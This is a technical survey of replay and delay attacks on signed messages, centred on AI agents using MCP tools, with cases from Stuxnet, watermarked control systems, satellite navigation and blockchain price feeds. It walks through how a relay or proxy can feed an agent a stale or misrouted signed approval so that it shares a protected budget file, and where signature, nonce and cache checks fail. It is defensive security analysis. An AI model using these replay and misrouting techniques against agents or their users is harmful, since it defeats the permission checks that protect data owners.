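The lifetime is a weak guard against delay because the client starts counting it when the result arrives. If an attacker holds the result for d seconds, the client trusts it until it is about d + lifetime old. For example, suppose the server sends a permission list at 9:00 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the owner removes the auditor at 9:02. If a relay delivers the list at 9:10, the client treats it as fresh until 9:15. Limiting d would require a separate time limit on the request.

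An attacker who blocks messages can extend this further. A server may send a notification that cancels a cached result early, but the attacker can withhold it. When the lifetime ends, the client should fetch the result again, but if the fetch fails, it may keep using the old one, and the specification sets no limit on how long. An attacker could therefore keep the auditor on the list for as long as they block every fetch, unless the developer made the client stop using the old result when a fetch fails.

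The specification calls the lifetime a hint, not a guarantee. A hint works for a list of tool names that rarely changes, but it is a poor basis for deciding permissions.

Software differs in whether it caches tool outputs by default. The official Python kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, answers an identical call from its cache only if the earlier result came with a lifetime, so by default it sends each tool call to the server. The caching component of a separate Rust library, documented in fastmcp_server's *caching.rs*, keeps tool outputs for one hour unless the developer changes the setting for a tool.

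An hour is long enough for the cache to cause the replay in the budget-file example without an attacker. If the component matches calls by tool name and arguments, it answers the agent's 9:29 question with the approval from 9:00. A new nonce wouldn't reveal this if the server signs each reply after the cache has supplied it. The developer has to turn off caching for tools that report permissions, balances or anything else an agent checks just before acting.

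### State that a server signs for itself

MCP does have a rule against replay, but it protects servers. A tool sometimes needs more information before it can finish a call, such as a user's confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how this works when the server has no memory of earlier requests:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input, and attaches a string called `requestState` that holds whatever it will need later.
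3. The client collects the user's answer.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new id, with the answer and an exact copy of the string.

The string passes through the client, so the server must assume an attacker may have written it. If the string affects permissions or the tool's decisions, the server must protect it with an authentication code or a similar method. To limit replay, the server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the string, and check them all when the string returns.

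A context-bound signature needs these fields, but the specification warns that they don't guarantee single use. Suppose a user confirms a $500 payment to Bob, and the client sends the confirmed call twice within the expiry time. The user, the request and the string are the same both times, so both calls pass. A server that must accept the call only once has to record that the string has been used. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that implementers still have to choose a replay policy.

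The client gets no comparable protection. A server could sign each tool output together with the client's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the request, and the client could record which outputs it had accepted. This would protect the client with the same elements that protect the server, but MCP neither requires nor defines it.

### A proposal to attest tool calls

SEP-2787 is a proposal for a signed statement, called an attestation, to accompany each tool call in the Model Context Protocol. It wasn't part of the protocol's July 2026 version. The protocol's mid-May index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, lists 32 final and 4 accepted proposals, and SEP-2787 is not among them.

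Some developers have started work on it anyway. In May 2026, vaaraio (2026), the GitHub account behind a library called Vaara, published an implementation of the format as it then stood, with four changes that Vaara had suggested. It sorts the signed information by where it came from:

- *Declared by the planner*: the agent's stated intent, the tool's name and the server.
- *Asserted by the issuer*: who signed the statement and for whom, when it was issued and when it expires, and a nonce.
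- *Derived from the call*: a fingerprint of the arguments, or another representation of them.

The grouping prevents a reader from giving every signed field the same weight. Software can recompute the fingerprint from the arguments, but it can't recompute the agent's intent, so a valid signature on the intent field proves only that the agent's planner declared that intent.

With this attestation, a server can detect changed arguments, an expired call or a reused nonce. The attestation doesn't cover the tool's output, so a relay could still answer an attested question about the budget file with an old approval. To prevent this, the tool would have to sign its reply together with the attestation's nonce, and the agent would have to check that the nonce in the reply matches the one in the attestation.

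### The MCPS draft

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing messages in both directions. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in March 2026 and revised it in August. The IETF's record lists the March version as an individual submission with no publication stream or responsible director. Sharif labelled the draft "Standards Track" to indicate its intended status, but the IETF hasn't adopted it. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

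In MCPS, each party has a passport, a signed credential that links its public key to a server address. To sign a message, the sender reduces it to a standard form, computes its hash, and signs four values together:

s = Sign(key, H(message) + nonce + passport id + timestamp)

The nonce is 16 random bytes that the sender chooses. The standard form means that two programs which write the same number as 1 and 1.0 still compute the same hash, so harmless reformatting of this kind doesn't cause a rejection. On arrival, the receiver does the following:

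1. Reject the message if its timestamp is outside the window, which is 300 seconds by default plus 60 seconds for differences between clocks.
2. Reject it if the nonce is already in the store.
3. Check that the passport is valid and meets the required level of trust.
4. Compute the hash again and verify the signature.
5. Store the nonce.

Because the receiver stores a nonce only after the signature passes, someone without an accepted passport can't fill the store with made-up values. A sender with an accepted passport can still flood it with validly signed messages, so the draft requires receivers to limit the rate of messages and delete expired nonces. The draft doesn't require the check in step 2 and the write in step 5 to be one indivisible operation, so two copies of a message that arrive together could both pass. Lan and colleagues' payment verifier does combine the check and the write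 in this way.

The default window is also long. In the earlier example of an approval that the owner revokes 5 seconds after the tool signs it, with clocks that agree, MCPS's defaults give the attacker

360 − 5 = 355 seconds

or almost six minutes. Developers can shorten the window to 30 seconds, but they can also extend it to an hour.

The draft deals well with a less obvious form of replay, in which an attacker alters the signature. MCPS uses ECDSA signatures, which consist of two numbers (r, s). If (r, s) is valid for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a published constant. An attacker can therefore make a second valid signature from the first without the key. A store that detected repeats by comparing whole messages would treat the altered copy as new. MCPS requires the store to compare only the nonce, which is the same in both copies.

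The draft weakens this protection by allowing a receiver, as a last resort, to drop the least recently used nonces when its store is full. A replayed message could then be accepted while it is still inside the window, as could happen with AttestMCP's limit of 1,000 nonces.

### Whether an MCPS reply belongs to its request

MCPS ties a reply to its request only through the MCP id. The signature covers the whole message, so nobody can change the id of a signed reply. But the reply contains neither a hash of the request nor the request's nonce, and the signed envelope doesn't name the recipient.

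Suppose two agents use the same permissions tool through one proxy, and each has an open request with id 7. The first agent has asked to share a public brochure, and the second has asked to share the budget file. If the proxy sends the second agent a copy of the signed "approved" for the brochure, the copy passes every MCPS check and has the expected id, so the agent shares the budget file. The attack fails if the answer names the brochure and the agent's software compares that name with its request, but MCPS doesn't require either.

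The draft offers optional protection against this by including a value from the encrypted connection in the signature. The two agents have different connections, so the copied message would fail verification. Legitimate messages would also fail if they passed through a proxy that ends one encrypted connection and starts another, and many companies run such proxies on purpose.

A client can get most of the benefit more simply by using a new long random string as the id of each request. MCP allows string ids and requires the server to repeat them exactly, so an MCPS signature on the reply would cover a value that nobody could have predicted and no other request shares. The id then works as a request nonce, with no change to either specification. The client also has to sign its requests and the server has to check those signatures, or a proxy could swap the ids of two requests before they reach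 the tool. Nobody has reported a test of this combination.

MCPS has no sequence numbers. An agent's software could sort the replies from one server by their signed timestamps, but the draft doesn't specify this step, and timestamps can't reveal a missing reply.

The August revision of MCPS also no longer fits the current MCP, because it depends on an opening handshake that the July version of MCP dropped. In MCPS, the client and server use that handshake to announce that they support signatures, then sign a hash of the exchange so that an attacker can't remove the announcements unnoticed. Sharif could move the announcements into the list of capabilities that every request now contains, but the signed exchange would need a new design.

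Even with the handshake, an attacker can prevent the signed exchange by removing both announcements. The client therefore needs a policy set in advance, as Luo and colleagues' shim does. In this case, the policy is to disconnect if the trust level is below a set minimum.

### Receipts and checks before an action

Several other drafts propose signed receipts, which record what an agent or tool did. Auditors can use a receipt as evidence afterwards, whereas the checks in MCPS are meant to reject a bad message before the agent acts on it.

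*Acta Signed Receipts* (Internet-Draft, August 2026) addresses the problem of operators altering or omitting entries in their own logs. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and the time, but not the raw request. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify it offline. In another draft, *XAIP Receipts* (2026), each receipt records who called which tool, who delegated the task, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. Both the agent and the caller may sign the same receipt.

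In the budget-file example, receipts might let an auditor establish the next day that the owner withdrew approval at 9:20 and the agent shared the file at 9:30. By then the file has already been shared, but the company can still find out whether the revocation arrived late or the agent ignored it, if the receipts record both when the tool signed each message and when the agent received it.

Valid signatures on individual receipts don't show that the set is complete. If an operator deletes one receipt, the others still verify. An auditor needs something that links the receipts, such as a hash chain, or a second copy that the operator doesn't control. XAIP's joint signature could help if the caller also keeps its copy, because the operator would then have to persuade the caller to delete it too. According to the XAIP draft, two signatures don't prove that the tool worked correctly or that the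 parties weren't colluding.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that checks tools and their responses before the responses reach the agent. The gateway can block a flagged response, clean it or only log it. It also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and input format, so it can detect a tool that changes after someone has approved it. The fingerprint doesn't cover outputs, so to catch a replayed approval from an unchanged tool, the gateway needs a separate check that the approval matches the current request or is recent.

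### Faults in released software

Fault reports can show that a check was missing or broken in a particular program, but not how often attackers exploited the flaw. Replays are also hard to count afterwards, because a replayed message looks genuine in a log unless the log records which request it answered.

Sharif's draft cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in production use, which found that 41% had no authentication. It also cites a scan of 39 agent frameworks, which found no MCP security controls in 13, partial controls in 17 and adequate controls in 9. Both sets of figures are second-hand, from a draft that argues for more security, and neither measures replay. But a server that signed its outputs without authenticating callers would make preplay easier, because anyone could collect signed answers from it.

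CVE-2026-25536 is a flaw in MCP's own TypeScript SDK that could send correct responses to the wrong client. MCP's ids do little to catch this error, because two clients that both count up from 1 will often have requests open with the same id. A signature that covers only the payload would also pass, because the response is genuine. A random id or a request nonce would expose the error, because the client that wrongly received the response never sent that value.

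A fault report for LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, describes state that crossed from one thread (a separate conversation or task) to another. If that state includes an approval, this is the cross-task replay that Zhi and colleagues tested in ReplayBench. Checking the signature only on arrival wouldn't catch it, because the approval arrived in the right thread and moved afterwards. The software would have to store the thread's identifier with the approval and check that it matches the current thread before the agent acts.

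Project Veraison develops software to verify attestation reports from devices. In its schemes for the TPM, a security chip that signs reports about a device's software, the verifier issued a nonce but didn't compare it with the one in the report. This fault, which became public in August 2026, left the verifier open to the stored-report attack that Wilson and colleagues describe.

Ordinary tests can easily miss a verifier's failure to compare nonces. A new report with the right nonce passes with or without the comparison, and a forged report fails on its signature either way. To catch the mistake, a developer has to submit a report with a valid signature and an old nonce, and check that the verifier rejects it.

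## Replayed and delayed readings from sensors and price feeds

Fault reports rarely show that an attacker exploited the fault. Some clearer cases come from older systems that acted on sensor data or signed prices, but these systems all differ from AI agents in ways that limit what the cases can prove about agents.

### Stuxnet's recorded plant readings

The malware Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. An early version, which reached a malware-scanning service in 2007, was built to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges while old readings hid the change. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, and McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5 The Missing Link*, analysed its code. The malware took over the industrial controllers that operated the valves and then worked as follows:

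1. It waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days. One condition was that certain valves stayed unchanged for 300 snapshots in a row.
2. It recorded the sensor inputs 21 times, one second apart.
3. It closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and replayed the 21 seconds in a loop in place of the live inputs.
4. When the attack was over, it returned to the first step.

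The old readings went to both the operators' screens and the plant's control program, so automatic alarms relied on them too. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

These readings were not signed, so the malware could overwrite the live values using what Langner calls "a simple memory write operation". A payload-only signature from each sensor wouldn't have stopped the replay, because the recorded readings were genuine. Signed timestamps or sequence numbers would have exposed the loop, but only to a device outside the infected controller, since malware that runs a controller can also skip its checks.

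McDonald and colleagues found that if the malware failed to record a normal pressure, it used values written into its code instead of replaying real readings. A signature would have exposed those values. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices controlling the relief valves read any pressure as normal. Those readings would have been fresh but wrong, so neither a signature nor a nonce would have exposed them.

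A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner found that it suspended the control program for up to an hour, rather than using the same recording trick, as many accounts wrongly claim. Any screen that took its data from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack. Centrifuge speed is normally constant, so a frozen value would have looked right. An agent that monitors something that rarely changes, such as a file's permissions, has the same difficulty telling an old cached answer from a current one.

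Stuxnet is good evidence that capable attackers consider replay worth building. It is weaker evidence of how well replay works, because nobody outside the operation knows how many controllers the malware infected or how much damage the pressure attack did. The attacker also controlled the machine that read the sensors, not just the route the readings took, and the readings went to people and a fixed program instead of a language model.

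### A small random signal in the commands

Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares a replay attack to burglars recording a security video and playing it back during the break-in. In 2009 he and Yilin Mo proposed a defence, now called physical watermarking, that doesn't need a signature from the sensor. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) proposes countermeasures for industrial control systems more generally.

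The check builds on a standard fault detector, which Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, set out in full. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict each reading. For one sensor, let yᵢ be the reading, ŷᵢ the prediction and P the normal variance of the difference between them. Over the last N readings, the detector computes

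g = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ P

and raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold. In normal operation g averages N. With several sensors, the differences form a vector and P becomes a matrix, so each term is (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)ᵀ P⁻¹ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ).

Without a watermark, this detector usually misses a replay. The controller bases its predictions on the readings it receives, so its predictions soon match the recording and the differences look normal. But in a system where small prediction errors grow instead of dying away, g rises without limit and the detector catches any long replay.

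A simple example shows what the watermark adds. Suppose a tank's temperature drifts each minute by a random amount with a variance of 1, in squared degrees. The sensor is exact, and each minute the controller cancels the last deviation from the target. It also adds a random amount e with variance q. The next reading, as a deviation from the target, is then

y = e + drift

and the controller, which knows e, predicts ŷ = e.

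Suppose the watermark e is +0.8 degrees this minute and the drift is +0.2. A genuine reading is +1.0, which is 0.2 above the predicted +0.8. If an attacker instead replays a reading from a minute when the watermark was −0.5 and the drift was also +0.2, the reading is −0.3, which is 1.1 below the prediction.

One such difference could be chance, so the detector needs many readings. Under replay, each difference contains the old drift, the old watermark and the present one, and its variance is

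1 + q + q = 1 + 2q

With q = 0.5 the variance doubles, and over 20 readings the average of g rises from 20 to 40. The watermark also disturbs the temperature, whose average squared deviation from the target rises from 1 to 1 + q. If the threshold allows a false alarm in 1% of windows, the chances of detection are:

| Watermark variance q | Average squared deviation | Replay detected in 20 readings | Replay detected in 60 readings |
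|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 54% | 94% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 90% | over 99% |

A watermark weak enough to add little control error is slow to expose a replay. In this tank, an even chance of detecting a replay within 20 minutes requires a watermark that raises squared error by 50%, and an attacker may have finished by then.

The general formula for the cost has the same shape. If J is the controller's usual cost, which combines deviations from the target with the effort of correcting them, then for one command signal

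J′ = J + (u + b²s)q

where u is the weight on effort, b is the strength of the command's effect, and s is the long-run cost of a deviation. In the tank, u is 0 and both b and s are 1, so the watermark adds exactly q. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) therefore treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem that balances detection against this loss.

Reading the sensor more often doesn't necessarily improve detection. Yaghooti and colleagues prove that detection fails altogether as the time between readings approaches zero, under their assumption that each reading becomes noisier as the interval shrinks. Very long intervals also weaken detection because control gets worse, so the best interval lies in between.

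Watermarking can reveal a delay as well as a replay. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) models an attacker who feeds the controller readings delayed by a fixed time τ. These readings don't yet reflect the latest watermark, so the prediction errors become correlated with it. In the tank example, the average of (y − ŷ) × e is 0 in normal operation and −q when the readings are at least one step late. The defender can therefore detect lateness without relying on the sensor's clock, which a tool's signature doesn't make possible.

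### Attackers who defeat a watermark

The scheme depends on keeping the random signal secret. An attacker who can read the commands and knows how the tank responds can correct the recording. In the example, they take the old reading of −0.3, subtract the old watermark of −0.5 and add the current one of +0.8. The result is +1.0, the value a genuine sensor would have reported.

A signature on each reading would prevent that correction, because the attacker can't alter a signed value. So signatures and watermarks protect each other to some extent. An attacker with enough signed readings could still get around both by choosing, each minute, an old one close to +0.8. Signed timestamps would rule out most of those old readings.

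Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that a detector which only watches the data can fail against attackers who know the model and have access to some of the commands and readings. They propose that the defender act on the system to expose such attackers, as watermarking also does.

The calculations above also need a good model. For linear systems, where doubling a command doubles its effect, engineers can calculate the detection rate and the cost exactly. According to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), extending these methods to nonlinear systems isn't straightforward.

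For a software agent, the main obstacle to watermarking is that most of its tools report on things it shouldn't disturb. It can't randomly change an owner's approval, for example, to test whether the permissions tool reports the change. A watermark is useful where the agent controls a physical quantity that the sensor measures, such as a room's temperature or the position of a robot arm. In other cases, a request nonce serves a similar purpose, but the tool has to sign it.

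### Navigation signals that arrive late

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so even a tiny delay changes the answer. For each satellite i at a known position sᵢ, a receiver at position x measures the apparent distance

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. With four or more satellites, it can solve for x and b together.

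Some systems, including Europe's Galileo, authenticate the data in their signals so that a receiver can recognise forged data. But the receiver measures the arrival time itself, and no signature from the satellite can cover that. Suppose an attacker picks up all the signals at a point a and rebroadcasts them at higher power, so that they reach the receiver after an extra delay d. The receiver then measures

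ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c × (b + d)

This is what a receiver at point a would measure with a clock error of b + d. The authentication succeeds, and the receiver reports the position of the attacker's antenna as its own.

The receiver's best clue is a change in its apparent clock error. If earlier, trusted signals show that its clock is right to within ε, it can reject any solution that implies a larger error. How much this helps depends on how fast the clock drifts. A clock that drifts by up to one part in a million is uncertain by 1 microsecond after a second without trusted signals, and by 3.6 milliseconds after an hour. A rebroadcast that adds 10 microseconds would stand out after a second but not after an hour, so an attacker has an incentive to jam the genuine signals for a while first.

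An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals has more freedom. To make the receiver calculate a false position x*, they delay signal i by

dᵢ = (|x* − sᵢ| − |a − sᵢ|) ÷ c + D

D is a delay common to all the signals. It must be large enough that no dᵢ is negative, because the attacker can't send unpredictable authenticated data before receiving it. If x* is 3 kilometres from a, D never has to be more than 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel that far. The receiver treats D plus the signals' travel time from the attacker as clock error. It could usually detect this attack with a clock accurate to 1 microsecond, but not with one accurate only to a millisecond.

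These limits follow from geometry and don't measure how often attackers succeed. They still matter to an agent that asks a delivery van's tracker where the van is. If the tracker signs its calculated position, the signature and nonce can both be valid even though the position is false, because the delay occurred before signing. A second source such as the van's wheel sensors could expose the error.

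### Choosing among signed prices

An ordinary user of a blockchain price feed can profit by choosing which genuine message to deliver, whereas the attackers in the cases above interfere with someone else's data. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) can't look up a market price by itself. Services such as Pyth therefore sign prices frequently, and a user sends the contract a signed price with each trade order.

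Pyth's *Best Practices*, a guide for developers who use its price feeds, warns under the heading "Adversarial Selection" that users can "see the price in the future before using a price from the past". Pyth's verification function checks the signature and the fee but not the price's age, so each contract has to set an age limit and enforce the order of timestamps. Even then, users may choose any price that passes these checks.

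Suppose a contract accepts prices up to 60 seconds old, and bitcoin has risen from $50,000 to $50,100 in the last minute. A user submits the signed price of $50,000 from a minute ago, buys at that price, and immediately gains $100 per coin at the expense of whoever funds the contract. If the price has fallen, the user submits the newest price or doesn't trade. Every signature is valid, and each price may be arriving for the first time, so a nonce cache wouldn't prevent this.

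The value of this choice depends on the age limit. If the price follows a random walk with a standard deviation of σ over one second, and updates are continuous, the average gap between the present price and the lowest one in the last W seconds is

σ × √(2W ÷ π)

With σ = $5, the average gap is about $31 for a 60-second limit, $15 for 15 seconds and $9 for 5 seconds. Cutting the limit to a quarter only halves the gap. Trading fees may cover the average gain, but users can wait for a minute in which the price has moved much further.

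The guide also warns about contracts that let a user open and close a position in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. The user could then borrow money, buy at one permitted price and sell at a higher one with no risk between the two trades. A minimum holding period prevents this. Charging a margin based on the uncertainty of each price reduces the gain from choosing between prices, but also makes honest trades more expensive.

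A better solution is to leave the user no choice of price. Pyth recommends the following procedure, called delayed settlement:

1. Record the time of the order, for example 12:00:00.130.
2. Round it up to the next scheduled price. With a price every 200 milliseconds, that is 12:00:00.200.
3. Execute the order only with a signed price that has exactly this timestamp.

The user has to commit before the price exists, so they can't pick a favourable one. This resembles a context-bound signature, since only one message is valid for each order. But if only the user can submit the price in step 3, they can withhold it and abandon every order that turns out badly. To prevent this, someone else must be able to complete the trade, or the user must lose a deposit if they abandon it.

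An age limit also has to apply to the right timestamp. *Possible usage of stale price information*, by the security firm Zellic, describes a flaw in the software that passes Pyth's prices to other blockchains. The software checked when the attestation (the signed statement of the price) was made, but not when the price itself was published, so an old price in a new attestation could pass. Zellic points out that the check showed only that the stream of messages was live. The documentation didn't tell developers to check the publication time either. After discussions with Pyth's team, Zellic rated this type of flaw critical.

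A permissions tool that signs an old record together with a new nonce has the same flaw. The flaw here involves outdated prices, not a user's choice among recent ones, and an audit finding isn't evidence that anyone lost money.

A smart contract applies fixed rules, so these cases don't show whether a language model would notice a suspicious choice of evidence. The same incentive exists whenever an agent lets the other party supply signed documents. For example, a borrower who gets a new signed credit score every day could send a lending agent the best one from the past month. The agent can prevent this by requesting the score from its issuer or by specifying the date in advance.

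### Replayed images and a robot arm

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replayed or delayed sensor data on a robot or vehicle driven by a language model. The closest work uses other kinds of controllers. *DynaMark* (2025) watermarks industrial machine tools with a random signal and trains a program to adjust the signal's strength as conditions change. Its analysis confirms that, without a watermark, replayed readings are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones.

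*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cameras. In its simulation, a neural network guides a robot arm towards a target and around a moving human arm. The attacker records camera images during normal operation and later substitutes them for the live ones. The robot may then move towards a person because the old images show that person somewhere else.

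Predicting every pixel of the next image would be difficult, so the defence works with a compressed version:

1. The software adds a random signal to the robot's movement command.
2. One network reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers should change after the command.
3. A detector adds up the differences between predictions and images over time and updates its estimate of the probability of an attack.
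4. If the estimate stays high for several updates in a row, a separate controller brings the arm smoothly to a stop without using the camera.

For a replay recorded in a similar situation, Parameshwaran and colleagues derive the approximate spread of the differences as

Σ_attack = Σ₀ + B(Σ_old + Σ_new)Bᵀ

where Σ₀ is the normal spread, Σ_old and Σ_new are the covariances of the recorded and present watermarks, and B describes how strongly the images respond to commands. This is the tank's 1 + q + q with matrices in place of single numbers. It also shows where the method is weak: if the camera hardly registers a small movement, B is close to zero and a replay looks normal.

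The defence assumes that the attacker can't observe the watermark and that the arm's own position and speed sensors are trustworthy. The safe stop depends on those sensors, so an attacker who also replayed their readings could interfere with the stop. The random signal can itself push the arm towards a person, so training penalises watermarks that bring the arm too close.

If a language model were choosing the robot's actions, the faster software that carries out each movement would probably have to add and check the watermark, because a model that takes several seconds to plan can't compare images with small random movements many times a second. The faster software could stop the arm or warn the model that the camera images are unreliable, but nobody has reported how a model responds to such a warning.

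Vehicles that share sensor data pose a different problem, because the sender often doesn't know who will receive it. In *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), a car broadcasts what it has detected, such as a cyclist behind a building, with a proof that the report meets a public safety standard. Generating a proof took 8 milliseconds in one case study, and checking it took 1 millisecond. A receiver that has never contacted the sender can't supply a request nonce, so it has to judge freshness from a signed timestamp and its own clock. At 50 kilometres an hour, a warning that arrives one second late leaves the receiving car about 14 metres less room to brake. A delay of a few seconds, which is acceptable for a price feed, would be far too long here.
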